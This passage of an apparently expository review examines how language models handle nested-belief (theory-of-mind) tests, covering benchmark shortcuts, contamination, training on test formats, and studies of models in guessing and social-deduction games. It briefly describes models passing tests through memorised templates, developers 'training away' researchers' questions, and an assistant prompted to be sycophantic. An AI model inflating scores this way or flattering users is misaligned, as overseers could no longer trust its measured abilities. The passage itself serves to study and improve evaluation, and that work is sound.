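You and colleagues also tested which part of the story Gemma's and Qwen's answers depend on. They blocked the model from using one paragraph while it processed the question and produced the answer, then measured how much less likely its original answer became. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the full question made the answer at least 100,000 times less likely. Hiding the paragraphs that settle the shorter prefixes had little effect. So a model doesn't seem to need the paragraph about where Amy thinks the cake is to say correctly where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is.

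Many of the wrong answers accurately report an event, but they answer a shorter question than the one asked. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's match the answer to a shorter prefix of the question. In cases like these, hiding the paragraph that supports the shorter prefix's answer had the largest effect 81% of the time for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, while hiding the paragraph that the model should have used changed almost nothing. At second order, most errors give the last person's own belief, the same mistake that GPT-4 made on Hi-ToM.

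To avoid this, You and colleagues built HopTrace, in which the language model reads the story once and writes the perspective records, and a program then searches for the latest supporting event for each prefix. Average accuracy on the certified prose questions is 76.6% with HopTrace, against 55.2% with step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly, so HopTrace's remaining errors on those questions come from how the model writes the records.

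HopTrace's advantage is mostly at higher orders. It reaches 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth, but only 67.0% at second, five points above step-by-step reasoning and no better than an older method, TimeToM (67.5%). HopTrace has a program do the search, so this small gain suggests that search isn't the main difficulty with second-order questions. The models seem to have trouble recording who saw whom, which second-order questions depend on. Because the program works out the nested beliefs, HopTrace's scores are weak evidence of whether the language model could do so itself.

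### Missing reasoning, or limits of memory and search?

People also do badly on HopToM. You et al. gave three of the stories to 20 adults, who got 33.3% of the certified questions right overall and 6.7% at fourth order. At second order, they got 31.7% of the certified questions and 76.7% of the controls right. The difference fits the idea that shortcuts raise scores, but it comes from only three stories.

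These scores don't show that the models match people, or that these adults lack second-order theory of mind. The adults couldn't reread the story while answering, whereas the models had all of it in their input. The adults got only 58.3% on first-order questions, which many four-year-olds can answer in a simple story, so they had probably forgotten much of what happened. They also got 58.3% on third-order questions, much higher than their second-order score, which also suggests that the details of the three stories strongly affected the results.

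Wilson and colleagues kept the story on the screen, and people still did poorly with five nested beliefs. In a second experiment, they offered a larger bonus, encouraged people to take their time and use pen and paper, and had them work up to the hardest question one belief at a time. Accuracy rose from 15% to 45%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the help, but these adults could clearly do better than they did at first. Even with the help, some got second-order questions wrong. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the number of characters, places and events a story needs to support a fifth-order question. HopToM's stories also have to support fifth-order questions, so its second-order questions may be hard for the same reason.

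Models don't forget a story the way people do, but they still have to find the right part of it. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 either a whole conversation or only the relevant part. GPT-4's accuracy on two-option belief questions was 65.9% with the whole conversation and 73.3% with only the relevant part, even though the beliefs were the same.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by having a program keep track of the story for GPT-4o. GPT-4o translated each story into a formal list of actions. The program checked the actions and recorded where everyone and everything was, and GPT-4o answered from that record. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on a test about people searching a house, where humans get 82.5%, and from 41.8% to 88.8% on one with several people who act and talk, where humans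 get 93.5%. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 27 to reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations and 13 to a faulty record.

Yi and colleagues conclude that such tests mainly penalise poor tracking rather than poor reasoning about beliefs. That goes a bit too far, because their program does some of the theory of mind as well as the tracking. It records what each person has seen and heard, which is a large part of working out who believes what. Most of their questions also don't involve beliefs about beliefs.

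In a variation on HopTrace that comes closer to separating the two, You et al. gave the models the search rules and had them look up the answers in the records themselves. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash dropped to about 30%. At least two of the models can therefore follow a chain of beliefs when they have the rules and a tidy record of who knows what. Together with the gains from written reasoning, this suggests that their low scores come largely from failing to build or search such a record when they answer directly. But applying rules that someone else has written is easier than knowing which rules to apply, and models don't get perspective records in ordinary conversation. Low HopToM scores therefore show at most that second-order reasoning is unreliable, not that it is absent.

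### When second-order questions are easier

If a second-order question really required an extra step, models should find it harder than a first-order one. Often they don't. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *XToM*, translated parts of three tests into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. On the FANToM questions, most models did better at second order than at first. These are some of the English results:

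| Model | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 66.4% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Each language has only 101 second-order questions, so a gap of eight or ten points could be chance. GPT-4o's gap of almost 20 points with step-by-step reasoning is too large for that, and it is about as large in the other four languages. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with the original FANToM in 2023, when one version of GPT-4 scored 49.1% on first-order questions and 63.0% on second-order ones.

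In an example from FANToM, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. The first-order question is what breed Kailey would think the dog is. A second-order question is what David thinks Kailey believes about the breed. David knows that Kailey was away, so he correctly thinks she doesn't know the breed. A model can therefore get the second-order question right by ignoring David and answering the question about Kailey. By You and colleagues' definition, the second-order question could still have an effective order of two, because David learned the breed from a conversation that Kailey missed.

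Ignoring David would make the second-order question only as easy as the first-order one, so something else must explain the reversal. The wording is a plausible explanation. "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" suggests that the answer is a breed, while a question about what David thinks Kailey believes suggests that she may be missing something. The models choose between an answer based on the whole conversation and one based only on what Kailey heard, and the second is always correct. Any wording that makes a model more likely to answer "she doesn't know" will therefore raise its score, whether or not it has worked out what David thinks. There are also about twice as many first-order questions as second-order ones, so the two sets may also differ in other ways.

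GPT-4's results on Kim and colleagues' other questions support the idea that models often choose the right belief without keeping track of who knows what. In the short conversations, GPT-4 got 73.3% of the two-option belief questions right, but it correctly listed everyone who knew the answer to the underlying factual question only 37.8% of the time. It got every type of question about the same piece of information right in 12.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% for people. One wrong answer fails the whole set on this stricter measure, and these results are from 2023, so the gap may well be smaller in newer models.

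The results on ToMi are harder to explain with shortcuts in the stories. In English, GPT-4o scored 96.0% on first-order questions and 93.3% on second-order ones. In Chinese, it scored 68.3% and 91.5%. DeepSeek R1 scored 37.2% and 96.4% in Japanese. The stories and questions are translations of each other, so their effective order is the same in every language and can't explain why second-order scores are so much higher than first-order scores in Chinese and Japanese but not in English. Something about the translated first-order questions probably confuses the models. Chan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 could reproduce some ToMi stories, which makes all these scores harder to interpret.

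The shortcut could be tested directly by changing what David believes. Suppose Kailey is still out of earshot when Linda describes the dog, but David wrongly thinks she's listening from the next room. The right answer to the second-order question is now that David thinks Kailey knows it's a golden retriever, and a model that ignores David will get it wrong. If models still did better on second-order questions of this kind than on first-order ones, the shortcut couldn't be the reason.

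## Memorised tests and altered stories

Even a question that requires tracking every layer of belief can be easy for a model that has seen it before. Researchers use the term contamination when test items, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders mostly have to infer contamination from the models' answers.

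Training data can inflate a score in three ways:

| What the model saw in training | Why the score rises | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | It can recall the answer | New or unpublished questions |
| The template, such as an object that moves while its owner is away | The usual answer is right again, whatever the names and objects | Altered stories in which the usual answer is wrong |
| Many questions in the test's format | It has learned rules that suit this kind of question | The same problems in another format, or deliberate training to measure the effect |

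Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", where a company updates its model on the new questions that researchers send it. The model then passes those questions without getting better at the underlying task. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models with openly available weights, which nobody can change between tests.

### Kosinski's new stories and the transparent bag

The dispute began in early 2023, when Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of 40 false-belief tasks, a 2022 version solved 70%, and GPT-3.5 averaged 93%. Keller and Eisenmann explain that an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories to keep the models from relying on memory. All the questions were first-order.

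The new stories controlled for memorised items but not for a memorised template. The character had a false belief in every story, so a model could pass by always naming the contents shown on the label or the object's original location.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed two of the stories so that these answers were wrong. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to the right answer, that Sam believes it contains chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. These are the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer after each change:

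| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes it | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | First container | 97% |
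| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | First container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | First container | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones. This argument is a good reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 had a general method, but eight altered stories can't establish how often it failed or why.

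Some of the answers were also unstable. When the transparent-bag story ended with what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt. The altered cat stories still include the line that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could lead a reader to think he hasn't noticed the cat. But GPT-3.5 made the same mistake with the transparent containers when the story had John look carefully around the room, so that line is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

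### Larger tests of the same alterations

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's whole set. On the original stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on the container instead of in it. Guessing would have produced some correct answers, so GPT-4 was making a consistent mistake.

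An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% on stories with transparent containers and 71.4% on stories where "on" replaced "in". Newer models may have learned the template better and become worse at noticing exceptions, but davinci-002 may also have done better than them because it was worse at false beliefs. In all the altered stories about moved objects, the right answer is where the object really is, so a model that ignores beliefs and names the real location will pass every one. Models therefore need to be tested on the original stories as well as the altered ones.

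Shapira and colleagues also give an example in which ChatGPT seems to fill in the missing part of a template. ChatGPT correctly answered a version of the story in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves before Michal moves it to box B. In the altered version, Natalie stays in the room while Michal moves the ring, but ChatGPT still answered that she would look in box A because she had not seen Michal move it.

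They suggest two reasons for such mistakes. People seldom write stories in which someone sees a thing and then correctly believes it is there, so models learn to predict a surprise. Developers also train models to be helpful, which may lead them to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including an unnecessary label. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a person watching a scene can ignore the label, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it. They add that in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, people also did worse on altered stories, although the models' scores fell further.

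Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), uses a much stricter test. Each of the 40 tasks consists of a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model must get all eight stories right to solve a task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do.

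The drop from 93% to 20% for GPT-3.5 makes the original result look much less impressive, but part of the drop comes from the scoring. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 82% of the individual stories right would solve only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4's 75% of tasks would correspond to about 96% of stories. A model that always gives the false-belief answer would solve no tasks, so GPT-4 can't have relied on that template alone. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reply that researchers should also test for other explanations, such as learned associations.

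### What a character can see

A model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't work out that Sam can see the popcorn, even if it could reason correctly about her belief once it knew that. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one step at a time. In one of their 14 stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. They ran each version of each story 20 times, using a version of GPT-4 from June 2023:

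| What the story spells out | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20.4% |
| It is "see-through" | 20.0% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20.4% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40.4% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 36.1% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 89.6% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27.1% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 55.7% |

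The sentence about recognising the contents is about as long as the one about recognising the label, so the added length can't explain the jump to 89.6%. Pi and colleagues also point out that the version GPT-4 passed is no closer to Kosinski's original stories than the versions it failed. Simple matching to familiar text is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's success.

Keller and Eisenmann take these results as evidence that models know too little about the physical world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. The table only partly supports that. Stating the physical fact directly, by telling GPT-4 that anyone can see inside the container, made no difference. GPT-4 did better when the story said what Anna did or recognised. Inferring what someone knows from what they see is a large part of theory of mind, and Pi and colleagues themselves call this inference arguably crucial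 to it. A story that says Anna "recognises what is inside" leaves the model little of this inference to make.

The same gap would matter more in a second-order question, where the model has to work out what Amy knows about what Ben saw. But the 2023 GPT-4 is an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models handle transparent containers.

### Three thousand practice questions

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model gains from training on the test format. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from the Hi-ToM story generator, covering orders zero to three, and 1,200 from ExploreToM.

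They trained each model in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model wrote its reasoning and an answer, and received a reward for a correct answer in the required layout. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answers. Lu and colleagues then tested the models on 600 newly generated fourth-order questions and on the public Hi-ToM set, which mixes orders zero to four:

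| Model | Fourth order: before | Reinforcement | Fine-tuning | Hi-ToM: before | Reinforcement | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 30.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| 1.5B | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| 3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| 7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| 7B, long-input version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 40.7% | 84.5% | 86.5% |

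After training on a few thousand practice questions, a model with half a billion parameters beat GPT-4o on both the fourth-order questions and Hi-ToM. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 46.2% on the fourth-order questions and 69.0% on Hi-ToM. Lu and colleagues give no separate second-order scores.

The fourth-order questions, which were meant to test whether the models could go beyond their training, are a weak test of this because most fourth-order answers in the public Hi-ToM set match the answer to a simpler question. A model that has practised orders zero to three may be able to answer most of them correctly without any new skill.

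Accuracy rose at every model size after reinforcement learning, but the written reasoning did not always improve. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter, and the two smallest models often just repeated the answer. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and apply the term to the 3B model as well, which seems too strong. The 3B model's responses also got shorter, but GPT-4.1, which rated the reasoning from 0 to 1 for coherence and accuracy, gave it 0.60 after training, up from 0.42. The long-input 7B model's rating rose from 0.52 to 0.72. These ratings are only a rough guide, since the untrained DeepSeek-v3 had the highest (0.83) but answered just 58.7% of the questions correctly.

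Lu and colleagues also gave the models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which scored 30.5% on the fourth-order questions on its own. It scored 91.8% with the long-input 7B model's reasoning, and 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence. With the 3B model's reasoning it scored 76.2%, or 55.8% without the conclusion. So the larger model's reasoning contained useful information, although earlier sentences may sometimes have revealed the answer too.

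Fine-tuning on answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, which suggests that these tests don't require explicit step-by-step reasoning. The fine-tuned models could still have tracked beliefs internally without writing anything down. However, fine-tuning reduced the models' scores on school mathematics problems to nearly zero, while reinforcement learning left them about the same.

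ExploreToM has a bare version of each story, like the ones used in training, and a version in ordinary prose. Reinforcement learning raised the 0.5B model's score by 33 points on the bare stories and 18 points on the prose versions. For the long-input 7B model, the gains were 55 and 36 points. Both models kept more than half of their improvement on the prose versions, so they had learned more than the training format. The gains on prose may have been smaller because some of the improvement depended on that format, or because the prose was harder to follow.

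### Searching for a test in the training data

When researchers can't inspect a model's training data, they can search public collections of similar text. Ackerman did this for a game about what players know. He searched four open collections (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4), which together contain about 4.6 trillion tokens, for exact matches to 12 distinctive phrases from the game's rules and scenarios. He also searched for four common phrases to check that the method worked.

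Six of the 12 phrases, including "Inside the room are an empty", did not appear. Five others appeared between 3 and 46 times, and "In the action phase", which other games also use, appeared 628 times. By contrast, "leaves the room" appeared more than 300,000 times. So the wording of the game was probably new to the models.

The search can't rule out private training data or a similar game in different words. It also provides little evidence about whether the models had learned the template, because "put the ball in the box" appeared over 3,700 times and stories about people leaving rooms are very common. Without written reasoning, six recent models correctly answered 99.7% of ordinary false-belief questions about Ackerman's scenarios. The models are unlikely to have memorised those questions, but the right answer was always what the character had last seen, as in the classic stories. The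 search didn't cover Hi-ToM or any other test of nested beliefs.

Another method is to compare a model's scores on public and hidden test questions. Shapira and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with SocialIQa, a test of everyday social reasoning whose makers keep some questions hidden. They found no significant difference between scores on the two sets, but considered the result inconclusive. The models could have learned from similar questions, which would help equally with both sets.

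Training on test data doesn't guarantee a high score. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. One of these tests asks, for example, whether "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk" implies "Ann thinks there is milk". GPT-4 scored 43% on that test, below the 63% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It may not have seen those questions in training, or seeing them may not have helped.

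### Which second-order scores have a control

The second-order results differ a good deal in how well they are protected:

| Result | Protection against memorised items | Protection against a learned template |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi: GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 | Weak: public since 2019, and both models could reproduce some stories | Partial: some stories leave out or repeat events |
| Hi-ToM: models from 2026 | Weak: public since 2023 | Partial: events vary, but a simpler answer is often right |
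| FANToM: GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 | Weak: public since 2023 | Weak: the answer based on what the absent person heard is always right |
| MoToMQA: GPT-4 | Good: the team withheld the stories until after testing | Weak: no altered versions |
| Second-order Sally–Anne story: GPT-4 | Good only for the altered versions | Good: includes altered versions |
| HopToM: models from 2026 | Good: newly written stories | Good: certified questions need a separate event for each layer, though simpler answers still sometimes match |

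The second-order Sally–Anne test adds a layer of belief to the classic story about a moved object. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten on this and other advanced tests. Large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order version but, according to Keller and Eisenmann, did not always pass the reworded and altered ones. Ullman found the same pattern at first order, though again in models from 2023.

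Progress on a public test such as ToMi is hard to interpret. In 2023, Shapira and colleagues turned 30 of its stories into sentence-completion tasks, and GPT-3.5 got 40% of the second-order items right. GPT-4o later got over 90% in the tests by Chan and colleagues. GPT-4o is a better model, but the format was also different and the model had evidently seen some of the stories. It did almost as well in Chinese, so it can't have depended entirely on remembering the English wording, but it could still have relied on the stories' template, which translation preserves.

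Memorisation is easy to check for in Hi-ToM because its program can generate unlimited new stories. A model that does better on the public questions than on new ones of the same order has probably seen the public ones. Lu and colleagues' scores don't allow this comparison, because the public set has a single score for all orders and the new set has only fourth-order questions. Even new stories wouldn't show whether a developer had trained its model on the same program's output, which Lu and colleagues found can add more than 40 points.

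HopToM's mix of prose, dialogue and free answers also offers some protection against format training. Its scores are the lowest among recent tests. Contamination could explain some of the gap between these scores and the higher ones on older tests, but HopToM's questions are also harder, and the published scores are not enough to separate the two effects.

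## When the other party's belief is about the model

In almost all the tests described so far, the model reads about people who have no beliefs about it. Several recent studies make the model one of the parties, but most measure something simpler than whether it knows what others believe about it.

### What a test has to include

A test of this ability requires another party to have a belief about the model, for example about what it knows or intends. That belief must be capable of being false, and the model must report it or act on it so that researchers can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

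Suppose Dana uploads a file for a model to read. The upload fails, but her screen shows "delivered", and a log in the model's input records both facts. If a researcher asks the model whether Dana thinks it has seen the file, the right answer is yes, even though it hasn't. The model can also correct her false belief by telling her that the file never arrived, since she otherwise has no reason to send it again.

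One such case isn't enough. A model might always answer yes, and a model that needs the room number may ask for the file whatever Dana believes. Researchers therefore need all four combinations of what happened and what Dana saw. These are the right answers to the question of whether Dana thinks the model has seen the file:

| | Dana's screen says "delivered" | Dana's screen says "failed" |
|---|---|---|
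| File arrived | Yes | No (her belief is false) |
| File did not arrive | Yes (her belief is false) | No |

A model that answers from its own input gets only the two true-belief versions right. A model that always says yes also gets two right. A model must base its answers on what Dana saw to get all four right. Researchers could then run the same versions with a different assistant in the model's place. If the model did better on those, it would be struggling to place itself in the situation rather than with nested beliefs as such.

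A test can involve second-order beliefs without any of them being about the model. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) includes a video test in which a white figure enters a red room while a yellow figure watches from the corridor. The model has to say which room the white figure believes the yellow one thinks it should be in. The white figure is in the same position as Peter in the birthday-puppy story, but the model is only watching.

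Programmers can also build the step into an agent. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) defines a second-order agent as one that works out what its partner expects it to do, then uses this to predict what the partner will do. Because such an agent is designed to consider its partner's beliefs about it, it doesn't show whether a model would do so without being told to.

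### Guessing two-thirds of the average

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses a well-known guessing game to measure what it calls self-awareness. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A good guess depends on what the other players will guess, which depends on what they expect everyone else to guess.

If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so a player who expects this should guess two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects the others to reason that far should guess two-thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. One more step gives 14.8. After k steps, the guess is

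gₖ = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which gets closer and closer to 0. Zero is also the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by being the only one to change. If everyone guessed some higher number, the target would be two-thirds of it, and a player could win by going a little lower. People usually stop after one or two steps.

Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2025. The prompts described the opponents as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials. Kim counted a model as self-aware if it guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans, and no higher against models like itself than against other AI models. Twenty-one of the 28 models met this definition. Among those 21, the median gap between guesses against humans and guesses against other AI models was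 20 points, and the median gap between guesses against other AI models and guesses against "AI models like you" was 0.

These are some of the median guesses:

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" | Self-aware, according to Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 7.75 | Yes |
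| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 | No |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both guessed lower against AI models than against humans, and made almost the same guess for the two kinds of AI opponent. Gemini failed because one median was half a point higher than the other, which is very weak evidence that one model is self-aware and the other isn't.

The larger problem is that the 20-point gap doesn't measure how a model reasons about its own decisions. By Kim's own account, the gap between humans and other AI models measures a general stereotype that AI models are more rational than humans, and only the gap between other AI models and "AI models like you" measures self-modelling. That second gap averages 1.15 points. All of it comes from the nine self-aware models whose median against other AI models wasn't already 0, and among those nine it averages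 2.7 points.

The medians of the other twelve models could not go any lower, as Kim acknowledges, so they can't show whether the words "like you" affect those models' guesses. The means suggest a small effect. GPT-4.1's mean guess was 5.10 against other AI models and 0.86 against models like itself, and 20 of the 21 self-aware models guessed lower on average against models like themselves. An effect this consistent needs an explanation.

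### A stereotype of AI players

People also guess lower against AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person version for money. The students' average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%, and most of the students who guessed 0 against the chatbots explained that the chatbots would reason their way to 0 or would cooperate. The students were not modelling themselves as AIs, so a belief about AI players is enough to produce the shift. The belief was wrong, because the two chatbots, which ran on the older models GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50.

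The students always played each other first, so practice may explain part of the drop. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session that began with the version against humans, the gap shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer significant.

Models respond just as strongly to descriptions of their opponents that don't mention AI. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) told five models that they were playing people with high or low scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone stops to check an answer that seems obvious. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.5 on average against high scorers and 27.9 against low scorers. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 and 24.9. Only GPT-4o mini had a small gap (19.4 and 23.9). The prompts also told the models that they had the same skills as their opponents, so some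 of the shift may come from playing a less able character.

The stereotype can therefore explain most of Kim's result. It can't directly explain the small effect of "like you", and a model may guess lower partly because it knows something about itself. But the phrase also suggests that all the players think alike. If they do, they will all guess the same number, and 0 is the obvious choice. A model can work this out without knowing anything about how it plays. A prompt about "AI models that are all alike" would test this explanation, because it suggests similar players but leaves out "you".

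Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a different game, in which players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Four models changed how much they cooperated when the researchers told them they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent". This is evidence that the label affects behaviour, but not that the models considered what their opponents believed about them.

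Kim's game doesn't test that either, because the models had no real opponents whose beliefs about them they could get right or wrong. The published guesses do allow a rough check on the stereotype, though. If the 28 models had played one another, each using its median guess against other AI models, the average would have been 7.8 and the target 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5, and all the models that guessed 0 would have lost. Like the students, those models overestimated how rational AI players would be.

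### Recognising the partner

Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, tested whether models can tell which other model they are dealing with. One model read an answer to a question on a topic such as mathematics or politics, and chose whether a GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama or Mistral model had written it. Models were best at identifying their own family, and otherwise did moderately well only with GPT. They identified 33.8% of the models released before their own training data ended, but only 14.9% of newer ones, so they seem to rely on having seen similar text in training.

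The evidence that models recognise their own family is weaker than it looks, at least for mathematics. GPT models scored an F1 of 0.37 at identifying GPT answers. F1 combines the share of GPT answers that the models identified with the share of their "GPT" labels that were right. If the five families were equally common, a model that always answered "GPT" would identify every GPT answer and be right a fifth of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.33.

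Models can also use a partner's identity when they are told it. In another experiment by Choi and colleagues, one model explained mathematics problems to a second model, which then tried to solve them. Some explainers were told the solver's name, while others were told only that it was "another agent". Naming the solver improved the accuracy of weaker solvers, such as Mistral 7B, by up to 10%. It made almost no difference for strong solvers, or when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the explainer. Choi and colleagues suggest that the explainers knew which solvers were weak and gave them more structured explanations.

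This is knowledge about the partner, and it can be useful without any idea of what the partner believes. The experiment did not depend on what the solver thought of the model helping it. In the missing-file example, Dana is the same person in all four versions, but the right answer changes with what she saw. A comparable test with two models would keep the partner the same and change only what it has been told about the model, for instance that the model is an expert or a beginner in mathematics.

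Choi and colleagues distinguish recognising a partner from situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise its own identity and circumstances. A model that suspects it is being tested has a belief about its circumstances. To represent the tester's belief, it would have to work out what the tester thinks, for example that the model hasn't noticed the test.

### Users who treat the assistant as having a mind

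*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which language models played both the user and the assistant, and labelled each message by who attributed a mind to whom. "What do you think?" counts as the user attributing a mind to the assistant. "I think that's smart" counts as the assistant attributing a mind to itself, so this label requires much less than a claim to be conscious. "It sounds like you have a great plan already" counts as the assistant attributing a mind to the user.

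In Yan and colleagues' simulations, about 34% of the users' messages attributed a mind to the assistant. Telling the assistant to be sycophantic made it attribute a mind to itself 15.2 points more often but barely changed the users' attributions. The results depended heavily on which model played the user. Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised attributions to the assistant by 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and by 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did.

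Assistants also attributed a mind to themselves 10.9 points more often when the user had just attributed one to them. Yan and colleagues point out that a user who asks "What do you think?" invites an answer that begins with "I think", so the increase need not mean that the assistants noticed the user's view of them and adopted it. The study doesn't test whether assistants track that view, because the researchers never asked an assistant what the user believed about it and labeled only what each side wrote.

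One part of the experiment resembles the example with Dana. In half of the conditions, the assistant had five facts about the simulated user, such as where they worked, and the user did not know that it had them. Some users were surprised when the assistant mentioned one. Users played by GPT-6.1 Sol asked how it knew in 9.4% of their messages, compared with at most 1.4% for any user model when the assistant had no such facts.

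An assistant that knew what the user believed might have explained where the fact came from before the user asked. But Yan and colleagues had told the assistants that the facts came from earlier sessions, so the assistants had good reason to expect the user to remember. The researchers could test this by telling the assistant that the user doesn't know about its memory, then checking whether it anticipates the question.

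### Players who think others suspect them

Games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon are designed to give players false beliefs about one another, because a few players have secret roles that the others try to work out. Researchers who use these games often measure only what players believe about others. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how an accusation changes an observer's beliefs about the accuser and the accused. The Avalon agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) also models only first-order beliefs. *MultiMind* (2025), however, gives a Werewolf agent explicit estimates of how much each player suspects every other player, including the agent itself.

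*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) compared players' predictions of what others thought of them with the others' own reports. After each public statement in a seven-player game of Mafia, the researchers' program copied every living player's conversation and privately asked the copy which players belonged to the mafia and who trusted or suspected that player. The answers never went back into the game. If one player predicted that another suspected it, the researchers could check what the other had reported at the same moment.

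In 30 games between DeepSeek models, players predicted suspicion in 1,105 of 5,301 comparisons, but the other player reported it in only 420. The ratio of predicted to reported suspicion was 2.63, compared with 1.53 in another set of DeepSeek games and 1.62 in games between GPT-4o mini models. These ratios don't measure accuracy, because the predictions could be about the wrong players. But at most 38% of the 1,105 predictions in the 30 games could have been right, since suspicion was reported only 420 times. Overall accuracy would also be misleading, because a player that never predicted suspicion would have been right 92% of the time.

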